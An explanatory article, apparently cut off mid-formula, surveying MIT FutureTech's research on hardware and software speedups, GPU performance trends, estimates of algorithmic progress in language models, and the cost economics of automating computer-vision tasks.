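# MIT FutureTech: measuring computing progress, the economics of AI automation and AI risks

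## The research group and its work on slowing computer chips

MIT FutureTech is a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies how fast computers and artificial intelligence improve, what drives the improvement and how it affects the economy. Neil Thompson, who trained in economics and computer science, founded the group in 2019 and directs it. The group is based at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) and has ties to the Initiative on the Digital Economy at MIT's business school, where Thompson also holds a post. According to the initiative's profile *Neil Thompson*, the group has over 110 researchers, which makes it one of the largest at MIT, and has attracted more than $25 million. Thompson's research partners include Google, IBM, Amazon, Microsoft, Accenture and Los Alamos National Laboratory, some of which design or buy the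 chips and models that the group measures.

The group now also studies the automation of work and keeps a database of AI risks, but its early papers are about hardware and the demand for it. The basic quantity in those papers is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

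Moore's law describes the supply of compute. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip, its tiny switches, would grow exponentially. The number went on to double about every two years, a pace that multiplies it by roughly a thousand in twenty years. A scaling law describes the demand for compute. It is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. In its usual form, each halving of the error multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, so if one halving takes 500 times the compute, two take 250,000 times.

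### What is left when transistors stop shrinking

For decades, smaller transistors were faster and used less power, so chipmakers could raise speed without overheating the chip. The power savings ended in the mid-2000s, and manufacturers turned to putting several processor cores on one chip. Transistors are now also near a physical limit on size. A thousand of them laid end to end are no wider than a human hair, according to MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can’t get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*.

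In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) asked where further gains in computing speed could come from. They called semiconductor physics and chip fabrication the "Bottom" of computing, and looked for gains at the "Top", in software, algorithms and hardware architecture.

Software is less efficient than it could be because fast chips let programmers tolerate waste. A programmer who needs a system to recognise "yes" and "no" may adapt one that recognises thousands of words, which saves work but makes the program slower. If each such shortcut is 80 percent as efficient as purpose-built code, twenty layers of them are about 1.2 percent as efficient (0.8 to the twentieth power), close to the hundredfold loss MIT CSAIL gives for this example.

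To find out how much slack there might be, Leiserson and colleagues took a standard operation, the multiplication of two matrices (square grids of numbers) with 4,096 rows and columns each. It requires about 137 billion additions and multiplications. A few lines of Python, a language that is easy to write and slow to run, took about seven hours on a modern machine. The researchers then rewrote the program in stages. The computer architect John Hennessy (2020) presented the speed-ups in a talk as round numbers:

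| Change to the program | Gain over the previous version | Gain over Python |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite it in C, which a compiler turns into machine instructions in advance | about 50 times | about 50 times |
| Divide the loops among the processor's 18 cores | about 7 times | about 350 times |
| Work on blocks small enough to stay in fast memory near the cores | about 20 times | about 7,000 times |
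| Use vector instructions, which process several numbers at once | about 9 times | about 63,000 times |

Mytton's *Paper notes* gives the unrounded speedups as 47 times for the move to C and 62,806 times overall. The last version finished in under half a second on the same chip.

Matrix multiplication is an unusually favourable case because its steps are regular and easy to divide. Leiserson acknowledged to MIT CSAIL that most applications will gain far less. The comparison also starts from unusually slow code, since Python programmers normally multiply large matrices with a library that already includes most of these optimisations. The example shows that software can be enormously wasteful, but it is weaker evidence that most software is. The paper's abstract describes the coming gains as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", so they would not be a smooth successor to Moore's law. According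 to the paper, they should come most readily in big system components. Thompson, quoted by MIT CSAIL, said firms such as Google and Amazon moved first because even a small improvement in software performance is financially worthwhile in data centres of their size.

### Specialised chips and the market for general ones

Hardware architecture offers similar gains. A chip built for one family of calculations can leave out circuitry that other programs need and run those calculations tens to hundreds of times faster than a general-purpose chip. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, examined how this specialization affects users who don't have such chips.

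The argument starts with the loop that improved general processors, or CPUs. Better chips attracted new buyers, whose money paid for the next round of improvement. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and new factories between 2008 and 2017. While the loop ran quickly, a specialised chip was a poor investment because ordinary processors soon caught up with it, but the loop then slowed. In an earlier brief on the same research, Thompson and Spanuth (2019) reported that processor performance per dollar rose 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 and less than 10 percent a year after 2008. A general chip improving by 48 percent a year closes a tenfold gap with a specialised chip in about six years, compared with about 24 years at 10 percent.

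As a result, smaller speed-ups were enough to make a specialised chip worthwhile. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (2019) quotes an example from the research: an application with a market of about 83,000 processors needed a 100-fold speed-up to justify its own chip in 2000–2004, but only a twofold one in 2008–2013. Firms that specialise must also rewrite their software, which Thompson and Spanuth estimate costs $11 per line of code. After paying for that, they have little reason to return to general-purpose chips.

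Each departure takes revenue away from general processors. Factories are also growing more expensive. A new one cost about $7 billion at the time of the brief, and only three of the 25 manufacturers that made leading-edge chips around 2000 still made them. With fewer buyers and higher fixed costs, general chips improve more slowly, which pushes more users to leave. Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to split into a "fast lane" and a "slow lane". The fast lane suits calculations that run in parallel, follow a regular pattern, fetch little from memory and tolerate low precision. Users whose programs lack these properties, or who are too few to pay for a specialized chip, stay in the slow lane with CPUs.

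The group's later work on graphics processing units (GPUs) allows a partial test. GPUs began as chips for drawing images and became the standard hardware for AI, which consists largely of matrix multiplication. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) assembled data on 102 GPU models that NVIDIA, the dominant maker, released between 2007 and 2025. They fitted an exponential curve, *Y* = *αe*^(*βt*), to each characteristic, where *t* is the year. The yearly growth rate is *e*^*β* − 1 and the doubling time is ln 2 / *β*.

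| Characteristic, all 102 GPUs | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| Speed with 32-bit numbers | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| Speed with 64-bit numbers, chips with many 64-bit cores | 40.1% | 2.05 years |
| Speed with 64-bit numbers, chips with few | 20.1% | 3.79 years |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years |
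| Price at release | 14.8% | 5.03 years |
| Power consumption | 4.6% | about 15 years |

A chip stores numbers more precisely when it uses more bits for each one. AI models can run with 16 bits or fewer, while many scientific simulations need 64.

The fast lane clearly exists. At 16 bits, GPU speed doubled faster than Moore's law would predict, and speed per dollar rose 40.8 percent a year, compared with less than 10 percent for general processors in the brief. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the rate for general processors is based on a government price index and the GPU rate on manufacturers' peak speeds and launch prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues also could not find launch prices for about a third of the GPUs. But these differences could not easily account for such a wide gap.

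The 64-bit speed of NVIDIA's best GPUs peaked in 2022 with the H100, then fell as the company gave chip space to circuits for AI. By 2025, AMD's top chip was about 63 times faster than NVIDIA's at 64-bit work. Scientists who had moved to GPUs for simulation were sharing a chip with a much larger group of customers whose needs were different, roughly the predicament that Thompson and Spanuth had foreseen for CPU users.

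Memory also lags, with the rate at which data reach the chip growing by 23 percent a year while 16-bit computing speed grows by 62 percent. Processors therefore increasingly risk having to wait for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

The study does not settle whether specialised chips are drawing money away from general-purpose ones, because it tracks neither CPU sales nor CPU investment. NVIDIA has a manufacturing process customised for its GPUs, releases a new design every year or two and makes some of the largest chips in existence. This counts against Thompson and Spanuth's original account, in which they expected specialised chips to use older manufacturing processes and so weaken demand for leading-edge factories. Chips like NVIDIA's help pay for advanced manufacturing, though their buyers get most of the benefit.

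The growth rates depend on what one counts. NVIDIA's own estimate, known as Huang's law after its chief executive, is that AI performance rose a thousandfold in eight years, or 138 percent a year. Part of that increase comes from comparing 16-bit arithmetic in the first chip with 4-bit arithmetic in the last, and Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the number of bits cannot keep shrinking. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated a much lower rate, 36 percent a year at 16 bits. It covered 170 devices, many of them little used for AI, and separated ordinary cores from the specialised matrix units that replaced them in AI work. The FutureTech rate is more relevant than Epoch AI's to a firm buying AI hardware. All three rates are for peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach.

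Using the same data, Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that the US export rules announced in January 2025 left a 23.6-fold gap in processing performance between NVIDIA's best chip and the best one it could sell to restricted countries. The potential gap shrank to 3.54-fold when the United States agreed in December 2025 to let approved customers buy the more powerful H200.

### How algorithms compare with hardware

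An algorithm is a procedure for solving a problem, and a better one can reach the same answer in far fewer steps, without a new chip factory. In 2010, US presidential science advisers wrote that gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded those from processors in many areas, but they based this on a single example. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) set out to measure the gains across a sample of algorithms.

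Sherry and Thompson compared the coursework of 20 leading computer science programmes and picked 11 subfields that recurred, among them cryptography, robotics and databases. For each subfield they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s, where one existed, which gave them 57 textbooks. Their sample consisted of the problems that the textbook writers had thought worth discussing. They sorted the algorithms into 113 "families", each made up of all the algorithms that solve one problem, and then searched more than 1,137 research papers for improvements.

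They counted a new algorithm as progress only if it lowered the worst-case number of steps as the input grows very large. One family of algorithms finds the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first, from 1977, took a number of steps proportional to *n*³ for a list of length *n*. Later versions reduced this to *n*², then *n* log *n*, and in 1982 to *n*. For a list of a million numbers, going from *n*³ to *n*² cuts the number of steps by a factor of about a million.

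Sherry and Thompson calculated a yearly rate of improvement by dividing the number of steps the old algorithm needed by the number the new one needed, then spreading the ratio evenly over the years. They compared these rates with the average growth of a standard processor benchmark from 1978 to 2017. Of the 110 algorithm families for which they could calculate a rate, 18 percent improved faster than hardware for problems with a thousand elements, 30 percent at a million and 43 percent at a billion. The median family improved by 6, 15 and 28 percent a year at those sizes, and improved faster than hardware only at about a trillion elements.

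The rates of improvement were very uneven, which the median doesn't show. Just under half the families barely improved. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, mostly because someone found a way to avoid a procedure whose number of steps grew exponentially. Hardware improved a little every year, while a family might go decades without improving and then improve a lot at once.

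Counting steps this way ignores constant factors, so an algorithm might look better on paper but run no faster. The matrix multiplication methods that look best on paper have this defect, and nobody uses them. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the full step counts for 65 percent of the families and found that including the constant factors made almost no difference overall.

The sample may not resemble everyday computing. Mytton, writing about the Leiserson paper, wondered how many published algorithms reach the applications that most programmers build. The textbook sample gives a rarely used algorithm the same weight as one that runs billions of times a day. It also leaves out methods that give approximate answers, such as neural network training, so the shares of 18, 30 and 43 percent do not measure progress in AI.

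### The forecast that deep learning would run out of compute

In AI, the group first studied the demand for computing power. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers on large sets of examples. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that it would come to need more computing power than anyone could afford.

Neural networks tend to work best with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside them, than training examples, so the parameters have to grow along with the data. The compute needed for training depends on the product of the two, so it rises at least with the square of the data. According to statistical theory, error can fall no faster than one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data and at least 16 times the compute. In theory, then, compute generally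 grows with at least the fourth power of performance.

In practice, the compute needed was much greater. Thompson and colleagues reviewed 1,058 research papers and plotted error against compute. On ImageNet, a standard test in which a program labels photographs, compute rose with about the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 500 times as much compute. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from the seventh power to nearly the fourteenth, or from 128 to about 15,000 times as much. A second measure of compute, the number of processors multiplied by their speed and running time, gave a power of about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for answering questions about a text and around 50 for machine translation.

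Thompson and colleagues extended the curves to estimate what lower error rates would cost. The best ImageNet error at the time was 11.5 percent, and training such a model cost on the order of $1 million. Getting to 5 percent means cutting the error by a factor of 2.3. On the fitted curve, cost rises with the fourteenth power of that factor, or about 100,000 times, to $100 billion. An exponential curve fitted the same data about as well and gave $10 billion billion. The two projections differ by a factor of a hundred million, so neither is a reliable cost estimate, and the researchers did not expect anyone to spend such sums. They used the projections to show how large an efficiency gain the field would need. Without one, they wrote, progress "along current lines" was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable.

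Spending has since gone the way they feared. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the compute demands of large AI models double every 6 to 10 months, or grow 2.3 to 4 times a year. Over the longer run, 16-bit speed per dollar has improved about 1.4 times a year. If both rates hold, the hardware cost of a leading model grows 1.6 to 2.8 times a year. Companies have kept paying, and by early 2026 NVIDIA's market value was $4.5 trillion.

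Algorithms also became more efficient. Thompson and colleagues had estimated that three years of algorithmic progress on ImageNet were equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute, though they doubted that this applied fully at the frontier. Combined with the GPU trend, that rate would cut the cost of a given result by about two-thirds each year and close a 100,000-fold gap in a little over ten years with no increase in spending. Scarcity has also pushed developers to be more efficient. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models on a few thousand H800s, chips that NVIDIA had slowed down to satisfy export rules, and reorganized the work to get around their limited bandwidth. Language models have also had large efficiency gains, though researchers dispute their size and causes.

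AI systems have kept improving and now write software and generate video, tasks that none of the paper's benchmarks measured. The forecast of steeply rising costs has held up well, but the forecast that those costs would soon halt progress has so far failed, because developers found more money and more efficient methods than past trends implied.

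## How fast AI algorithms improve, and why the estimates disagree

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers measure it by comparing how much compute models from different years needed for the same score. They can't count steps, as Sherry and Thompson did for textbook algorithms, because training a neural network has no natural end point, so more compute just gives a somewhat better model. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of FutureTech and Epoch AI, provides the standard estimate: the compute needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. In later work, much of it from FutureTech, researchers have disputed what that number means.

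### Adding time to a scaling law

Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations of language models on two long-established text benchmarks, WikiText and the Penn Treebank. Each evaluation gives the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In the scaling law they started from, one part of the loss shrinks as the model grows and another shrinks as the training data grow. They added time to both parts:

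loss = *A* / (*N* *e*^(*g*₁*t*))^*α* + *B* / (*D* *e*^(*g*₂*t*))^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the amount of training data and *t* the number of years since a reference date. The exponential terms increase the effect of each parameter and each word of data as methods improve. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the growth rates *g*₁ and *g*₂ add, and the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln 2 / (*g*₁ + *g*₂) years.

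Halving every eight months reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 each year (2 to the power 12/8). In the published version, Ho and colleagues give a 90 percent interval of roughly 2 to 22 months for the halving time, which corresponds to yearly reductions by a factor of 64 to 1.5. An earlier version gave a narrower 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months.

Growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms did. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the estimated rate implies that algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000, while the compute used for training grew about a million times. Ho and colleagues also ran a Shapley analysis, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. It attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to scaling and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

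No model in the data shows a saving of 22,000 times, or even 10,000. Larger budgets and better methods also arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues tried formulas in which the exponents *α* and *β* changed over time, and these predicted unseen models nearly as well as the formula they chose. The data therefore could not rule out that progress had mainly helped large models.

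### Testing innovations one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold saving by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and revised their results in 2026. They measured each innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an older method. Earlier work treated this factor as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues made it a function of compute, *f*(*C*), so the new method with compute *C*/*f*(*C*) performs as well as the old one with compute *C*.

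The researchers began with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. The largest gain, 1.87 times, came from applying normalisation before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A modern optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters during training, gave 1.67 times. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44 times, and a newer activation function gave 1.17 times. Different schedules for shrinking the adjustments as training proceeds made less than 5 percent difference.

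Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch to an early Transformer from the LSTM, the dominant language network before 2017, predicts that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. The measured figure was 7.9. For the changes made after 2017 alone, the predicted figure was 3.55 and the measured figure was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than in the Model T, so swapping parts one by one overstates what each new part contributed.

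Adding published estimates for innovations they did not test, such as better training data, brings the total to about 76 times. The 22,000 figure is about 290 times larger than that.

### Gains that grow with compute

The missing gains might appear only in larger models. To check, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of increasing size, up to 20.5 million parameters, and Transformers up to 29 million. They subtracted a fixed amount of loss that no model can eliminate and fitted a power law to the rest. The remaining loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the modern Transformer.

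Because of this difference in exponents, the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. For an LSTM to keep up, its compute has to grow as the 1.39th power of the Transformer's (0.093 divided by 0.067), so each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. Within the range of the experiments, the advantage grew from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. Reverting the Transformer's post-2017 components barely changed its exponent, so those innovations seem to help small and large models about equally.

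A change in how developers divided their compute between model size and training data also mattered more at large scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and training data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute developers would have wasted by following the older advice, although for many models it is unclear which approach the developers used.

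They then extrapolated everything to a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's recipe | 352 times | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 0.57 | 16% |
| Innovations that help equally at all scales | 2.6 times | 0.41 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 3.53 | 100% |

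Gains multiply, so each one's share of the total is calculated from logarithms. The total gain of 3,360-fold has a base-10 logarithm of 3.53, and the two changes that depend on scale contribute 3.12 of that, or 88 percent. The 22,000-fold figure is 6.5 times as large as this total, and better data or innovations outside the study could account for the difference.

A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 averages about 2.1 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with the 2.8 times a year in the earlier study by Ho and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the dates, because Ho and colleagues counted their 22,000-fold gain from 2014. Over the same eleven years, that gain would average about 2.5 times a year.

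The estimate's weak point is its extrapolation from experiments of roughly 10¹⁷ FLOPs to a budget about 100,000 times larger. The result depends heavily on the gap between the two exponents. If that gap is 25 percent narrower or wider, with the curves still matching the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is much more reliable than the total. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs.

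If the extrapolation is roughly right, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress partly reflects yearly budget growth. A developer who adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips would appear to improve its algorithms every year when measured against the LSTM. The choice of reference model can even determine whether any progress appears. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of these models grows 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, over which their advantage stays at about twofold.

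The results also imply that small developers gained much less than large ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over the period, compared with the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives in a decade.

### What falling prices measure

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast the cost of inference, or running a trained model, was falling for a given quality of answer. They calculated each model's cost on a benchmark by multiplying the amount of text it processed by its price per unit of text, using data from April 2024 to late 2025. They regressed the logarithm of that cost on the model's score and the date. Among models that offered the best combinations of score and price, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI prices were falling by a factor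 of 13 each year.

Prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins. To limit the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can host these models because their parameters are public, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of running them. They then divided the price decline by the decline in hardware prices and attributed the remainder, a factor of about 3 per year, to algorithms.

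That figure is an average of very different trends. Across all models, the cost of achieving the highest scores on a test of expert knowledge fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell by a factor of 1.7. An earlier working version, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, gave a range of 3 to 10 times for efficiency gains.

Three times a year is almost the same as the 2.8 that Ho and colleagues found, but they tracked how much compute it took between 2012 and 2023 to train a model to predict text, while the other study tracked the price of answering test questions in 2024 and 2025. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argued that the agreement is a coincidence. On this account, the training figure is mostly an artefact of the scale-dependent gains found in the LSTM experiments, and the inference figure comes mainly from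 distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Distillation lowers the price of a given quality of answer, but somebody still has to train the large model first.

One reader objected that distillation should improve efficiency only once. Byrnes replied that the large models keep getting better, so a small model distilled from this year's best is better than one of the same size distilled from last year's. Neither gave a measurement of how much of the threefold fall is due to distillation.

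Byrnes also tried to break down a more recent fall in training costs. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open model, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes guessed that the 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the chips and 8 from better data. The split is speculative, and Byrnes has no experience of training language models, but better data is a plausible cause that neither the LSTM experiments nor the price study isolated.

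Other readers listed many newer techniques missing from the LSTM experiments. A member of the FutureTech team answered that the study stopped at mid-2023 because it was meant to explain the gains Ho and colleagues had found.

### Estimates of much faster progress

If distillation and better data matter this much, developers who follow the leaders should improve very quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell about 60-fold a year according to a weighted average of the slopes, and 16-fold according to the median.

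The slopes for individual scores ranged from about 2x a year to about 30,000x. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought this suggested the method was unreliable, and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. Scher removed both and got estimates of 44x and 16x a year, and Shah withdrew the claim about the two models. Shah still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, and partly because newer models reason at length before answering, which shifts compute from training to inference. They agreed that 3x a year is too low for catching up. After weighing other evidence, Scher forecast 20x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

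Anson Ho, first author of the eight-month estimate, responded to the critics in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho accepted that a few scale-dependent innovations could explain much of the measured progress, but called the extrapolation from small LSTMs heroic. An earlier version of the LSTM study had extrapolated to 10²³ FLOPs, where it estimated a gain of over 20,000 times. Ho also thought better data explained much of the progress, since models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho's new best guess was a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. It is higher than the 2024 estimate largely because it includes post-training, in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

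In 2025 Parker Whitfill raised an objection that Ho took especially seriously. The 2024 formula depends only on a model's size, data and date, so it treats every laboratory as having equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill pointed out that this is false and can bias the result in either direction. For example, if laboratories with better methods also tend to train larger models, the formula cannot separate the effect of the methods from the effect of size. According to Epoch AI, progress might be up to nine times slower than Ho and colleagues had estimated.

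### How much developers differ

FutureTech's next study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), dealt with this problem by giving each major developer its own term. It used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of a model's score depends on its training compute, release period and developer.

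Compute explained 32 percent of the variation between models. The developer explained 14 to 18 percent (the "secret sauce" in the paper's title), and the release period explained only 3 to 10 percent, depending on the sample. Nearly half the variation remained unexplained. Many of the 809 models are modified versions of the same base models, so the modifications probably account for part of the unexplained variation.

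The release-period effect is a new estimate of shared progress. Matching the performance of models from late 2024 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023, a gain of roughly 3.5 times per year. The entire gain had arrived by the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, so the regression does not show steady improvement, even though the annual rate again looks close to 2.8. Among major developers alone, the gain shrinks to about 2 times and is not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

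Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models used compute about 61 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's advantage was 2.3 times. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. But the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show any advantage over small developers. These companies rarely disclose their models' size or training data, and Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates.

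Compute mattered most at the frontier. Between Llama 2 70B in 2023 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, the best score rose from 30 to 85 percent and training compute grew about 5,000-fold, enough to account for the whole improvement. Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute needed for a score of 15 percent fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of about 8,000 when smaller ones are included. The study leaves out reasoning models, so it offers little evidence about the methods behind the most recent advances.

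### Whether small developers catch up

A 2025 paper from the group, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson), had predicted that models trained on small budgets would eventually come close to the best. It compared a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose spending grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms that improve by a factor of 2.8, the rate from Ho and colleagues. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 3.9 a year and the leader's by a factor of 14.

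Each extra unit of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Under the paper's scaling law, the part of the loss that training can still remove falls about 19 percent a year for the small developer and 34 percent for the leader. If the two start level, the leader's advantage grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, because the leader has little left to gain. Under an older scaling law, the advantage peaks after about ten years.

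The LSTM experiments undercut the assumption that every developer gets the full 2.8 times a year. If algorithms help large models more, a developer with $1,000 gets less, and private methods would hold small developers back further. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) treated scale-dependent gains as extra growth for the leader, which leaves the long-run convergence intact. In their analysis, private methods could slow small developers substantially, but the gap in loss still eventually closes as long as shared progress continues at some exponential rate.

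They found that the choice of measure matters more. On any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, small developers eventually catch up. On a measure without a limit, they catch up only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. For example, a model that makes an error on 1 percent of a task's independent steps can finish a task of about 69 steps half the time. Cutting the error rate to 0.5 percent raises its success on a single step only from 99 to 99.5 percent, but doubles the length of task it can finish half the time to about 138 steps. Users will soon see little difference between a cheap model and the best one on single steps, but will keep noticing it if they hand over ever-longer projects.

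## When it pays to automate a task with AI

An employer who could hand work to AI has to compare the cost of the system with the pay of the people who do the work now. Economists have mostly measured AI exposure instead, meaning which work tasks AI could perform or assist, regardless of cost. They usually take the tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and judge from each description whether AI has a matching ability. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues used this method to estimate that language models could at least partly automate about half of all tasks. Such a figure can't show how soon automation might happen, because it leaves out how accurate a system would have to be and what it would cost. It also combines tasks that AI could take over with tasks where it could only help.

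### What a vision system costs

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues added the missing steps for computer vision, in which a program interprets images. They went through almost 20,000 O*NET tasks and picked out 420 that depend on looking at something, such as checking products for damage or scans for disease.

They then surveyed people who knew each task about the accuracy it requires, averaging nine answers per task. The required accuracy largely determines how much training data a system needs. Under the scaling law in their model, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many examples. About 40 percent of the tasks need more than 95 percent accuracy, which is beyond the range of the experiments behind that law, so the cost estimates for those tasks are extrapolated.

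Svanberg and colleagues compared the full cost of a system over five years with workers' pay and benefits for the time they spend on the task. They assumed that a firm automates when the system is cheaper. Engineering adds $1,765,000 to the system's cost to build it and $242,840 a year to maintain it. Both figures come from a single case study of a project that predicted time series and did not involve images.

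MIT FutureTech's example is a small bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients for spoilage makes up about 6 percent of a baker's duties, so a camera system that did this would save about $14,000 a year in wages. Including benefits, and discounted at 5 percent a year, the saving over five years is about $95,000. Building and maintaining the system over the same period would cost about $2.9 million, excluding data and computing. At those prices, a company would need about 150 bakers to break even.

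Most employers, like the bakery, would not save money by automating vision tasks. These tasks account for 1.6 percent of worker pay at US businesses outside farming, and only 23 percent of that pay was for tasks worth automating at the costs of the time. About 36 percent of jobs include at least one exposed task, but only 8 percent include one worth automating.

The 23 percent estimate is fairly robust within the model. Changing any single cost assumption, such as cutting engineering costs to a fifth, raised it to 33 percent at most. Svanberg and colleagues also tried a "bare-bones" case in which data and computing are free and a small team builds the system for $165,000. The share then rose to 49 percent, but the bakery would still need nearly 40 bakers for automation to pay off.

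Costs have to fall a long way before much more vision work is worth automating. If the price of a system halves every year, tasks that account for half of the pay for vision work become worth automating by 2026, but if it falls by 10 percent a year, the share is still below half in 2042. Computing was getting 22 percent cheaper each year, but engineers' salaries and the cost of collecting data do not fall with the price of chips.

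Sharing a system has a larger effect. If one system did the same task for every firm in the country, automation would already be cheaper than workers for tasks that account for 88 percent of vision wages. But a seller would have to win over thousands of firms, many of which would not want to share their data, and a system trained to find broken bones on X-rays may be useless for finding tumours on ultrasound. Svanberg and colleagues therefore expected shared services to spread slowly. They calculated that even if prices halved each year, automation would remove at most 6 to 8 percent of vision wages in any year. By comparison, US private employers eliminated 11 percent of their jobs in a normal year before the pandemic.

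Little historical evidence supports the model. Its measures explained 10.9 percent of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations from 2010 to 2020, barely more than the 10.7 percent explained by the best earlier measure. The 23 percent figure also does not apply to AI in general. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledged that language models transfer between contexts much better than vision models do, so a firm using one may not need a custom system.

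### Automating part of a task

The 2024 model allows a firm only two choices, a system as accurate as a worker or no system. In March 2026 Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, let the firm choose any level of accuracy and leave the rest of the work to people. The cost of a task then becomes

cost = [*δ*(1 − *r*(*a*)) + (1 − *δ*)] × labour cost + *κ*(*a*)

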